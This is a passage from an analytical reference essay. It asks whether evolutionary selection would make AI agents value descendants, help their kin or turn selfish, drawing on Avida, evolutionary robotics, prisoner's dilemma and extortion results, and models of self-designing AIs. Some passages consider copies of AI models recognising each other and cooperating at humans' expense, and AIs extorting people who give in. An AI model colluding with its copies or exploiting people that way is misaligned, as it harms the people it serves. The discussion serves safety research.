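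No published simulation seems to have given agents inherited goals that can refer to their own descendants. Rewarding agents for giving birth wouldn't be enough to make them want descendants as such, because an agent could seek births and then let its offspring starve, much as an animal can want sex without wanting young.

### A proposed test

The following design is this reference's own proposal. It uses a grid world like Ackley and Littman's, but each agent can choose when to reproduce and can feed its offspring. It can also see how many living descendants it has. The agent learns a model of its world, uses it to predict the results of several plans, and picks the plan with the highest value of

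$$U = w_F F + w_B B + w_D D + w_S S$$

Here *F* is food eaten, *B* is births, *D* is the number of living descendants and *S* is the number of blue stones in the world. Agents can turn spare energy into stones, which have no use and stand in for the coral reefs. Offspring inherit the four weights, which mutate independently and always add up to 1, so only their relative sizes matter.

The experimenter sets how accurate the agents' models are and how far ahead the agents plan, then runs the four combinations of understanding and change from the earlier table. In the changing worlds, the nourishing food changes colour from time to time, and so does the best family size. Sometimes many poorly fed offspring survive, and sometimes only a few well-fed ones do. An agent that values births will then make serious mistakes that an agent that values living descendants can avoid.

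Each combination also needs a neutral control. Hanson's prediction gains support if the weight on descendants rises well above its level in the control when the world changes and agents understand it. It loses support if the weight on food comes to dominate even under those conditions, especially in runs that start with a majority of agents that value descendants. If far-sighted agents that value stones keep their share of the population when competing with agents that value descendants, the substitution problem is real.

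After evolution, the experimenter can check what the weights do. Setting the weight on descendants to zero should make parents stop feeding their young, unless they feed them for some other reason. The experimenter can also alter the agents' models so that they expect all reproduction to stop soon. Agents that want descendants should then use their remaining energy to keep their offspring alive, while agents that reproduced as a means to more stones should start making stones.

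The design gives agents the concept of a descendant, so it can show whether selection favours the goal of having descendants once that goal is available, but not whether evolution would produce it. A fuller version would also need a fifth weight for the offspring of relatives, because when agents copy themselves exactly, a sister's offspring carry the same variant as an agent's own. An agent that valued both equally might do better than one that valued only its own descendants.

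## Do digital organisms and evolved robots help their relatives?

A heritable variant can spread by making its carriers help one another reproduce, even if the helpers leave fewer offspring themselves. Biologists account for this with inclusive fitness, which adds an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness, to its own reproductive success.

### Hamilton's rule

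In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that selection favours helping when

$$rb > c$$

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and *r* is their relatedness. In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) quote Hamilton's values for *r*: one for clones, one half for siblings and one quarter for half-siblings.

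Suppose a program can give up two copies of itself so that a neighbour can make five more. If the neighbour is an exact copy, *rb* is 5, which is more than 2, so selection favours helping. Selection also favours helping a sibling, because half of 5 is 2.5, but not a half-sibling, because a quarter of 5 is 1.25.

Relatedness measures how much more likely a recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the helper's variant, not simply how much code the two programs share. If 60% of a population carries a helping variant and 80% of recipients do, relatedness is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 0.5. If helpers picked recipients at random, only 60% of recipients would carry the variant and relatedness would be zero. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that the general form of the rule also covers recipients that share the variant for reasons other than family ties.

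It is therefore imprecise to say that selection favours "more descendants". If a program gives up two copies so that its exact copy can make five more, it has fewer descendants, but its variant gains three copies. A program might also have many descendants that have lost the variant through copying errors, and those don't add to the variant's numbers.

Researchers can also easily count the same offspring twice when they calculate inclusive fitness. Suppose two exact copies help each other, and each gives up two offspring and gains five. Together they have six more offspring than they would have had without helping. To calculate the effect on each copy's inclusive fitness, we take the five extra offspring it caused its partner to have and subtract the two it gave up, which makes three each and six in total. If we also added the five that each copy gained from its partner's help, we would get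 eight each and 16 in total.

Biologists still argue about this accounting. Fromhage and colleagues propose that organisms look designed to maximise "folk inclusive fitness", which adds back the effects of other individuals' actions. Wild and West reply that this measure alone doesn't predict the direction of selection. The double-counting problem seems a good reason to agree with them.

### Robots that share food

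Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested Hamilton's rule on simulated robots. They put eight small wheeled robots and eight food items in a square arena 50 centimetres wide, and rewarded the robots for pushing food to a white wall. Each robot had a neural network with 33 inherited connection weights. The network controlled wheel speed and whether, for each item delivered, the robot kept a reward of *c* or gave it up, in which case the other seven robots split a reward of *b*.

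The researchers set relatedness by cloning. A group of eight random robots had a relatedness of zero, and a group of eight clones had a relatedness of one. Seven clones and one outsider gave about 0.75, and other mixtures gave about 0.5 and 0.25. The researchers evolved 20 populations under each combination of these five levels and five ratios of cost to benefit, 500 populations in all. Each population had 1,600 robots in 200 groups and ran for 500 generations. A robot's chance of passing on its genome depended only on the rewards it received itself, so the scoring did not favour relatives.

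The robots shared about half of their food at the start. Sharing rose to a high level wherever relatedness was greater than *c*/*b*, and fell almost to zero wherever it was lower. Where the two were equal, selection should neither favour nor oppose sharing, and sharing stayed at about half on average but varied widely between populations, as expected from chance. These populations served as a neutral control, and they show no sign of a strong mutation bias.

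This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers fixed the costs and benefits in advance and made them additive, as Hamilton's original rule assumes. But the experiment adds evidence that the rule holds even when genes affect behaviour in complicated ways. Derivations of the rule usually assume that mutations have small effects, but in two treatments that the researchers examined, over 40% of test mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter.

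*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes an earlier experiment in which helping also required coordination. Pushing a small token rewarded only the robot that pushed it, while pushing a large one took at least two robots and rewarded the whole group. According to Winfield, unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, and related robots cooperated to push the large ones.

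Clones also evolved to help each other often in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*. The researchers paired each robot either with its own clone or with a random member of a population of 100, and ran ten simulations of 500 generations for each kind of pairing. Robots with unrelated partners had evolved to avoid helping, because they helped even less than they did by accident when the researchers made the partner invisible.

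### Whom to help

Waibel's robots couldn't choose whom to help because they all looked the same, started in random positions and had no memory, so they shared with the whole group. In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* (2010), Clune, Goldsby and colleagues used Avida to test which recipients selection favours helping when programs can choose more precisely. Their programs reproduced sexually, so offspring were not exact copies of their parents. Each donation took 5 units of energy from the giver and gave a neighbour 50, and a program could make up to 100 donations in its life. The researchers ran every experiment 50 times.

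Programs first had access to an instruction that donates to a parent or offspring, and they evolved to use it almost 100 times each. When they could donate only to a random neighbour, selection acted against donating, even though neighbours in Avida are often related. This is probably because neighbours also compete for space, so the offspring of a program that receives help may overwrite the helper's offspring.

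The researchers then added an instruction that donates to any neighbour whose genome is at least 85% similar. Programs used it about 90 times each, and donations to parents and offspring fell below ten. The new instruction was more accurate because about a third of the donations in the first experiment had gone to parents or offspring that were less than 85% similar.

A third instruction, which the researchers expected to be even more accurate, lost to donations based on similarity. It was a version of what biologists call a "green beard", a variant that gives its carriers a visible marker and makes them help anyone else who has it. In Avida, programs with this instruction donated only to neighbours that had used it at least once. The best explanation for its failure is cheating, because a program that donated once qualified for help from every other donor. When the researchers raised the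 requirement to 25, 50 or 100 donations, programs evolved to make about that many and hardly any more.

Clune and colleagues solved the problem by making programs donate only to neighbours that gave exactly as many donations as they did. A mutant that gave less could no longer receive help from more generous programs. This rule outperformed all the others, and donations stayed near the maximum for thousands of generations. It worked even when offspring were placed at random across the world, so that neighbours were rarely family. Givers and recipients differed by about 53 changes in genomes of 100 instructions, compared with 14 when programs helped parents and offspring.

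Help within families needs no such rule to limit cheating. When a program mutates to give less, its closest relatives keep helping it, so its offspring gradually replace those relatives. Once the cheaters have only one another for help, more generous distant relatives can replace them. Clune and colleagues present this as a thought experiment, but it fits their finding that help among kin rose almost to the maximum without a qualifying number.

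### Programs that destroy themselves

*Suicidal selection* (Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria, 2019) tested whether programs in Avida can evolve to die for their relatives, starting from an ancestor that doesn't. Programs could gain a self-destruct instruction through mutation. Each time a program ran it, the program had a 5% chance of dying and affecting neighbours up to two cells away. In one treatment, its death made the offspring of nearby kin run five times as fast. In another, its death made the offspring of nearby non-kin run at a fifth of their normal speed. Control runs kept the deaths but removed their effects on neighbours. The researchers ran each treatment 30 times for 60,000 units of Avida time, or about 2,000 generations.

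Self-destruction evolved in both treatments. By the end, 12.5% of programs ran the instruction when it helped kin and 7.1% when it harmed non-kin, compared with 0.09% in the controls, which rules out mutation bias as an explanation. The 5% chance of dying also matters, because it lets many carriers reproduce before the instruction kills them. The instruction evolved less reliably when it helped kin than when it harmed non-kin, and in some of the kin runs it didn't evolve at all.

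Success depended on how wide a circle counted as kin. The researchers varied the number of differences that two genomes of 100 instructions could have and still count as related:

| Differences allowed | Ran it when it helped kin | Ran it when it harmed non-kin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.09% |

(The setting with three differences is the one described above. Vostinar and colleagues give 12.5% for it in one comparison and 10.3% in another.)

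If only exact copies count as kin, each death helps about seven neighbours early in a run, compared with about 20 when kin can have up to three differences. If everyone counts, deaths also help cheaters, the programs that lack the self-destruct instruction. Later in those runs, each death helped about 18 cheaters, compared with fewer than five when the limit was three differences. When self-destruction works by harming non-kin, a narrow definition of kin doesn't have the drawback of reaching few neighbours, because each death then harms more competitors. In *Models of Altruism by Phenotypic Similarity*, Bavik (2024) lets the breadth of the definition evolve instead of fixing it in advance.

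These experiments show that benefits to kin are enough for self-destruction to evolve, but the conditions favoured it. The simulator identified kin perfectly, the effect on neighbours was very large, and programs had no other way to gain extra speed. Offspring also appeared next to their parents. *More Bang For Your Buck* (Johnson, Strauss and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier work by Goings and colleagues, in which suicidal helping was more likely to evolve with this arrangement than in a well-mixed world.

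Johnson and colleagues also let programs sense their surroundings. The programs could explode and kill unrelated neighbours, and one instruction let them check whether relatives filled less than a certain share of the nearby cells. Programs evolved to use this instruction. Those that could use it killed more competitors per explosion and beat programs that exploded without checking.

### What this implies for copies of an AI agent

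Two exact copies of an AI agent have a relatedness of one when they compete with agents of other kinds. Hamilton's rule then predicts that selection will favour any help between them that adds more copies than it loses, a much lower threshold than for siblings. But if every agent is identical, there is no variation for selection to act on. The copies may still help each other, but only because of how people trained them or earlier selection.

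Near copies are harder to predict. Two versions of a model might share almost all their weights but differ in the ones that make a model help. Suppose agents recognise each other by model name or writing style. If further training removes an agent's tendency to help but leaves its name or style unchanged, the agent can receive help without giving any, like the programs that donated once. Where such cheaters leave more copies than helpers do, high overall similarity won't protect cooperation.

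Agents could reduce this risk by helping only those whose weights match their own exactly, if they had a reliable way to check. This would exclude cheaters with altered weights, but also every improved version. A public record of how much each agent has helped others would be closer to Clune and colleagues' successful rule, though agents would then have a reason to fake it. Signals with many parts may also help. Bavik, Mehta and Weissman (2023), in *50 shades of greenbeard*, find that altruism persists robustly when individuals compare themselves on several traits at once.

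Cooperation among copies may also begin more easily in AI than in nature. In *Suicide, Signals, and Symbionts*, Vostinar (2017) argues that the origin and maintenance of cooperation are separate problems, because a lone cooperator surrounded by non-cooperators probably won't last long. A company can avoid the problem of origin by releasing thousands of copies of a helpful agent at once.

None of this is strong evidence against Hendrycks's prediction of selfishness, because that prediction is compatible with AIs cooperating with one another at humans' expense. In two of the Avida experiments, programs evolved to die in ways that helped their relatives only by harming others.

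The results are even weaker evidence about what agents want. Waibel's robots had no information about who their relatives were. In the experiments by Clune and Vostinar, the simulator compared the genomes, and the programs only ran an instruction. Johnson's programs came closest to representing relatives, because they stored a single true-or-false value for whether few relatives were nearby. But that value describes a program's surroundings and doesn't represent the relatives' success as a goal. The experiments therefore support the claim that agents act as if they care about their relatives, but provide no evidence about explicit goals.

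Making donations poisonous would help to distinguish a habit of donating from a desire for relatives to reproduce. Clune's programs would keep donating to their relatives until selection removed the habit, but an agent that wanted its relatives to reproduce would stop if it could learn that its donations harmed them.

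## Do evolutionary games favour selfish or cooperative strategies?

Unrelated agents can also evolve to help each other if they meet often enough to return favours and punish betrayals. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and their results are directly relevant to Hendrycks's forecast of selfishness.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. These are the usual payoffs to the player whose move is on the left:

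| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the partner does, so selection favours defection if players meet only once. But two defectors score 1 each, when they could have scored 3 each by cooperating.

Repetition helps because players can respond to what their partner did before. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *w* that the same two players meet again. In *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), the political scientist Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton used this model to study strategies such as tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Tit-for-tat players get 3 a round from each other. A mutant that always defects gets 5 from them in the first round and 1 in every later round, so tit for tat does better if

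$$\frac{3}{1-w} > 5 + \frac{w}{1-w}, \qquad \text{or} \quad w > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A mutant that alternates between defecting and cooperating scores 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on against tit for tat. Tit for tat resists it only if *w* is above 2/3, which means that players expect more than three rounds together. No other strategy scores higher against tit for tat than whichever does best among the two mutants and plain cooperation.

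Cooperation requires uncertainty about which round is last. If both players know, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first.

Defection can resist invasion too. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses the first round to each of them and never recovers the loss. If *w* is 0.9, tit for tat scores 30 against itself and 9 against a defector, while a defector scores 14 against tit for tat and 10 against another defector. In a well-mixed population, tit for tat therefore spreads only if it starts as more than about 6% of the population.

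### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 Axelrod invited people to submit programs for a tournament in which every entry played every other. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recount that tit for tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport, finished ahead of 13 other entries. It then won a second tournament of 63 strategies, whose entrants knew the results of the first.

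Tit for tat never outscores its partner in a match, because it defects only after its partner has. It won by getting most of its partners to cooperate, while more aggressive programs spent many rounds in mutual defection.

Knight and colleagues got the surviving code for the second tournament running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the repeats, and a more elaborate relative of it by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so Axelrod's result was likely but partly luck. The researchers also ran a tournament with 272 strategies, and tit for tat didn't make the top 16. An evolutionary algorithm had produced the winner and several others near the top. These strategies cooperated with one another and seem to have gained by exploiting weaker ones. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017)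 describes training strategies of this kind against more than 170 opponents.

But a tournament differs from evolution because weak entrants stay in it however badly they do. If scores determined numbers of offspring, the easily exploited strategies would disappear, and so would the profit from exploiting them. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that when researchers turned the tournament into an evolutionary simulation, it almost always ended with a population of mutual cooperators in which tit for tat prevailed.

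### Mistakes

Tit for tat is seriously weakened by accidental defections. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another accident interrupts them. When accidents are rare, the players eventually spend only a quarter of their time in mutual cooperation, and each averages 2.25 points a round instead of 3. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random in the second tournament, cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and tit for tat lost its lead. Borufsen's program finished above it, but only in tenth place.

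Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied two strategies that recover from mistakes. Generous tit for tat sometimes cooperates after its partner defects. Win-stay, lose-shift (also called Pavlov) repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 and switches if it earned 0 or 1. The table shows how likely each strategy is to cooperate after each possible round. The last row is an extortion strategy, described below.

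| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Generous tit for tat | 100% | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Extortion (factor of 3) | 85% | 50% | 27% | 0% |

After an accidental defection, two win-stay, lose-shift players both defect for one round and then return to cooperation. But if a win-stay, lose-shift player accidentally defects against someone who always cooperates, it gets a payoff of 5 and keeps defecting.

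Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, analyse a version of the game in which a cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to benefit its partner. Win-stay, lose-shift resists every rival in their main comparison if the partner gains more than twice what the cooperator gives up. In simulations where mutants could have any strategy that depends only on the previous round, strategies like win-stay, lose-shift came to dominate in larger populations, where average payoffs were also higher.

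Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, found that evolving populations settled on either cooperation or defection, depending on factors such as the mutation rate and how quickly new players replaced old ones. A player has less to gain from building up cooperation when its next partner is likely to be a stranger or to behave unpredictably.

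### Extortion

Three decades after Axelrod's tournaments, it looked as if researchers had missed something. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a player can force a fixed relationship between the two scores, whatever its opponent does. They call these "zero-determinant" strategies, after the mathematics of the proof. An extortion strategy makes sure that the player's gain over mutual defection is χ times its opponent's:

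$$s_X - 1 = \chi\,(s_Y - 1)$$

Here $s_X$ is the extortioner's average score per round and $s_Y$ is the opponent's. With χ = 3, the extortioner uses the strategy in the last row of the table above. Its opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns the opponent 1.91 points a round and the extortioner 3.73. If the opponent refused to cooperate, its score would fall towards 1.

Press and Dyson also simulated an opponent that started out defecting and made small changes to its strategy whenever they raised its score. Against an extortioner with a factor of 5, this opponent ended up cooperating fully in every run, scoring 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. An opponent that understands what is happening might hold out for a better offer, but that works only if the extortioner is willing to change its strategy.

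This sounds like strong support for Hendrycks, but Press and Dyson's extortioner faces a single opponent and never meets its own kind. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, put such strategies into populations. One of their examples is a "score-setter", a zero-determinant strategy that holds any opponent to an average of 2 points. These are the scores per round for the strategy on the left:

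| | Against a score-setter | Against win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Score-setter** | 2 | 2.45 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 2 | 3 |

The score-setter wins every match with win-stay, lose-shift, by 2.45 to 2. But when score-setters make up 90% of the population, they average 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2.45, or about 2.05, while win-stay, lose-shift players average 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3, or 2.10. Win-stay, lose-shift players also average more at any other mixture, so the score-setters die out, however many there are at the start. Adami and Hintze confirmed this in simulations with 1,024 players.

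Extortioners do even worse against their own kind. If each of two extortioners enforces a gain three times the other's, both gains must be zero, so each gets 1 point a round. An unconditional cooperator in a population of extortioners gets 1.91 against each and can therefore invade.

Beating an opponent is therefore different from spreading through a population. The more a strategy spreads, the more of its score comes from meeting copies of itself. Hendrycks's argument that an agent gains by having more options, including harmful ones, applies to an agent in an unchanging world. It leaves out what happens when the agent's descendants use those options on one another.

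Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that selection can favour generous strategies over extortionate ones. They call a strategy generous if it either shares the full rewards of cooperation or ends up with a lower score than its opponent. They started 1,000 simulated populations of 100 players with extortion strategies and allowed only zero-determinant strategies to arise, and the populations evolved towards generosity. When they allowed any strategy that depends on the previous round, populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as chance would predict.

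A generous strategy that penalises defection too lightly can be invaded. When an opponent defects against a generous zero-determinant strategy, both players score less than they would under full cooperation, and the generous player loses more. Stewart and Plotkin show that when selection is weak and the population is large, such a strategy resists all invaders only if the defector loses at least about half as much as the generous player does.

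Strategies can match or beat their opponents and still spread, as long as they cooperate with copies of themselves. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes CAPRI, a strategy that remembers three rounds, cooperates with its own kind and never lets an opponent outscore it in the long run. It took over evolving populations under a wide range of conditions. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* describes a later strategy, found with machine learning, that remembers two rounds and beats a wide range of opponents one-on-one. When researchers added it to a varied population, it spread and raised the overall level of cooperation.

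### When exploiters do well

Exploiters have a better chance if they can recognise each other. Adami and Hintze considered score-setters that carry a tag and cooperate with anyone else who has it. These score-setters beat unconditional defectors once they make up more than 20% of the population. If the defectors also learn to recognise and cooperate with their own kind, the score-setters need more than 69%. Recognition can evolve without anyone designing it. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) trained strategies to do well in evolving populations. Some of those that best resisted invasion had developed "handshakes", opening moves that let a strategy recognise a copy of itself.

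Adami and Hintze expect any such advantage to be short-lived, because rivals will evolve to copy the tag. The same kind of cheating defeated the simplest green-beard programs in Avida. Their argument is less reassuring for AI, since copies of a model may be able to identify each other in ways that outsiders can't easily fake.

Population size also affects how well extortion does. In a population of two, a player can get ahead by making its only rival worse off. Hilbe and colleagues show that in a direct contest with extortioners, win-stay, lose-shift is sure to have the higher average score once the population has more than 1 + χ players, where χ is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, that means more than four players. In larger populations, extortioners may help cooperation to evolve. Because they do no worse than defectors in a population of defectors, they can drift into it, and win-stay,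 lose-shift can then displace them.

The most important exception for Hendrycks's forecast is a game between two separate populations, where extortioners never play each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts playing against symbionts, the smaller organisms that live inside them. When both evolved at the same speed, neither side could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they first adapted to their hosts, which then evolved to extort them and ended up with over 90% of the surplus from cooperation. A population that changes slowly can win such a game because the other side has time to give in.

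AIs and humans are also separate populations, but it isn't obvious which of them changes more slowly. Human genes change far more slowly than AI models do, but people can change how they treat a product within days, while the model behind it may stay the same for months. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory experiments in which people played against computers that used either extortion or generosity. Extortion earned more when the sessions were long enough and people knew they were facing a computer. More than half of the extortioners finished with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. People had a good reason to give in, since holding out would not make the program change its strategy.

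### When preferences evolve

In all these games, an agent inherits a rule for choosing its next move, so words like "selfish" and "generous" describe only its behaviour. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a kind of model in which agents instead inherit preferences and choose the actions that best satisfy them. The material payoffs of those actions then determine how many offspring the agents leave. Of all game models, this kind comes closest to evolving values, because the preferences are explicit goals that can differ from fitness.

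Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, uses this approach to ask why anyone would retaliate after the damage is done. Suppose a raider can either attack an owner's stores or leave them alone. If it leaves them alone, the raider has one offspring and the owner has three. If it attacks and the owner does not retaliate, the raider has three and the owner has one. If the owner retaliates, neither has any.

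An owner that cares only about its own payoff never retaliates, because retaliating would leave it with no offspring instead of one. If raiders can see an owner's preferences, they will attack the self-interested owner but leave alone an owner that enjoys revenge, because it would retaliate. The vengeful owner has three offspring instead of one because raiders know it is willing to act against its own interests.

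If raiders can't see what owners prefer, a rare vengeful owner is attacked as often as other owners, retaliates, and leaves no offspring. Selection then favours selfish owners. If more than two thirds of owners are vengeful, raiders stop attacking, but this protects selfish owners equally well, so vengeful owners gain no advantage.

Selection can favour vengeful owners even if raiders don't always identify them. If most owners are selfish and a raider can identify a vengeful one with probability *p*, the vengeful owner leaves 3*p* offspring on average, compared with one for a selfish owner, so vengeful owners do better when *p* is above one third.

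Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) studied the general case and found that when agents can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome has to be efficient. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual cooperation. When agents can't see each other's preferences, a stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own action. In a single prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. They also found that some inefficient equilibria can become unstable even if agents see each other's preferences very rarely. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, shows that this depends on how reliable the observations are. Rare observations can destabilise such an equilibrium if they are fully reliable, but signals that contain almost no information can't, however often agents receive them.

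Alger and Weibull (2019), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, review this literature and conclude that evolution favours purely selfish preferences only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. If agents with a rare preference meet each other more often than by chance, selection favours agents that also give some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as they do. If everyone's preferences are known, selfish ones are unstable in virtually all games. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that when agents can choose their partners, neither selfish preferences nor preferences for efficient outcomes always prevail.

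These results are a problem for Hanson as well as for Hendrycks. Payoffs are numbers of offspring, so an agent that cares only about its own payoff is the closest these models come to an agent that values descendants. Hanson assumes that such a goal can only help an agent choose better actions. But if others can see the goal, it also changes how they treat the agent, and the owner that wants only offspring has fewer than the owner that wants revenge. A defender of Hanson could reply that a far-sighted agent would anticipate this and commit to retaliating, perhaps by rewriting its own code. That seems right for software that can prove what code it runs. But if the rewrite replaces its goal, the agent and its copies will then value revenge instead of offspring.

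Making preferences visible doesn't necessarily favour cooperative ones. In the hawk-dove game, sensible opponents would back down from an agent known to love fighting, leaving it the whole prize each time. Visibility could therefore protect humans from selfish AIs or help aggressive AIs intimidate everyone else, depending on which preferences are available and who responds to them.

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, points out that designers can choose how visible an AI system's preferences are, whereas in nature biology constrains this. Designers would also have to make preferences hard to fake. A selfish owner that only looks vengeful deters raiders as well as a truly vengeful one, but avoids the losses from retaliating when someone attacks by mistake. Selection would then favour the fakers until raiders stopped believing that owners who looked vengeful would retaliate, and the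 truly vengeful owners would lose their protection too.

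## What is selected when people choose which AIs are copied?

In a breeder scenario, an AI's fitness depends on what its breeders measure. Two models from 2026 predict what such selection would produce. One is a theory of AIs that design their own successors. The other is a simulation of AIs that people select with alignment tests, which are meant to check whether an AI behaves as its developers want.

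### A tree of programs

Kenneth Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* contrasts DNA mutations, which are small, random and roughly reversible, with AIs designing their successors. An AI may design a successor very unlike itself, and its descendants will almost certainly never return to an earlier program. Harris therefore arranges programs in an endlessly branching tree, where each program branches into the successors it might design.

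Two quantities determine which programs spread:

- **Design probabilities.** $Q_{mn}$ is the chance that program *n*, when it designs a successor, designs program *m*. It follows from the program's code, and people don't control it.
- **Fitness.** $f_n$ is the amount of computing resources that people give to program *n*'s successors. They might base it on how well the program does some other job, or on their own judgement after talking to it.

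If $y_n(t)$ is the amount of program *n* in generation *t*, the next generation is

$$y_m(t+1) = \sum_n Q_{mn}\, f_n\, y_n(t)$$

A program's own fitness is a poor guide to its long-run success. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but every successor designed in its line has a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but every successor designed in its line has a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line is three times as large as B's. After three generations, B's line is larger, by 4 to 3, and it doubles every generation after that.

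Harris measures this long-run success with the lineage exponent:

$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

Here $Z_n(s)$ is the size of program *n*'s line after *s* generations, starting from one copy. The exponent is the average factor by which the line multiplies each generation, so it is 1 for A and 2 for B. As with survival of the flattest, the winner is the line that grows fastest when we account for what happens to its offspring.

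### The binary-tree example

In Harris's main example, every program has two possible successors, one fitter than its parent ("up") and one less fit ("down"), and is equally likely to design either. The root has a fitness of 1. The first step changes fitness by 1/2, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8 and so on.

| Program | Fitness | Lineage exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 | 2 |
| Up | 1.5 | 2 |
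| Down | 0.5 | 1 |
| Up, up | 1.75 | 2 |
| Up, down | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Down, up | 0.75 | 1 |
| Down, down | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Each exponent equals the fitness that the program's descendants would approach if every later step went up. This limit is 2 for the root (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) and 1 for the "down" program (0.5 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …).

The two first-generation programs each start with half the population. The "up" program's line grows to 75% in the second generation, 90% in the third and about 96% in the fourth. Within that line, "up, down" is fitter than the root, but its share eventually falls to zero as well, because its descendants can never exceed a fitness of 1.5.

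A program's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the program's descendants are also the ancestor's descendants. When every program has a well-defined exponent, only programs whose exponent equals the root's can have descendants that keep a share of the population. Harris calls this winnowing.

Something similar happens with real coding agents. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) studied trees of agents that rewrite their own code. An agent's own benchmark score correlated only weakly with its descendants' later success (0.27 to 0.44). Pooling the test results of the agent and all its descendants so far raised the correlation to between 0.63 and 0.78. Some of that increase may come simply from having more test results, but choosing parents by the pooled score also produced better coding agents than earlier methods did, with less computing time.

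A breeder can keep a program that performs modestly and return to it once its descendants turn out well, which was not possible in the competition that drove out high mutation rates in Avida.

### When does fitness rise?

Selection doesn't guarantee that fitness rises. In Harris's simplest counterexample, each program designs exactly one successor, which is less fit than its parent. Fitness can then fall towards zero because there are no alternative successors to select from.

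When a capable AI designs a worse successor, the temporary loss can be a step towards a later gain. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with one coding agent and let agents produce 80 modified versions. They chose parents mainly by benchmark score but gave every working agent some chance of being chosen. The best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, compared with 20% for the original. Its ancestry included two agents that scored lower than their parents.

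Harris proves that average fitness converges to the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself.

Ordinary self-copying isn't enough. Suppose a program with the maximum fitness of 2 designs an exact copy of itself 10% of the time and something useless otherwise. Its exact copies do the same, so their number changes by a factor of 2 × 0.1, or 0.2, each generation, and they soon become rare. Locked copies would double every generation. With ordinary copying, Harris can guarantee only that the population's long-run growth factor here is at least 0.2, and average fitness may keep going up and down.

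The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine helps lock in improvements, since it keeps every working agent available as a parent. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working version, one bad modification made later improvement harder, and the system performed worse.

A drawback of locking is that when fitness has an upper limit, locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population. Fitness then reaches its maximum, but the population has nearly stopped designing anything new. If fitness has no upper limit, a new program can always outgrow the locked ones, but most of its successors may be useless. Programs with low fitness can then remain a large part of the population indefinitely.

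Even programs with maximum fitness may not be good for people. Harris shows that if a program's expected benefit varies smoothly with its fitness and stays within limits, the average benefit settles at the level that goes with maximum fitness, but that level could be low. And if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, the average fitness of the others matters little.

### What the theory implies for valuing descendants

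The lineage exponent is close to what Hanson expects evolved agents to care about, because it measures how well a lineage does in the very long run. Harris's theory supports the claim that lineages that keep building successful successors will win, even against programs that are fitter at first.

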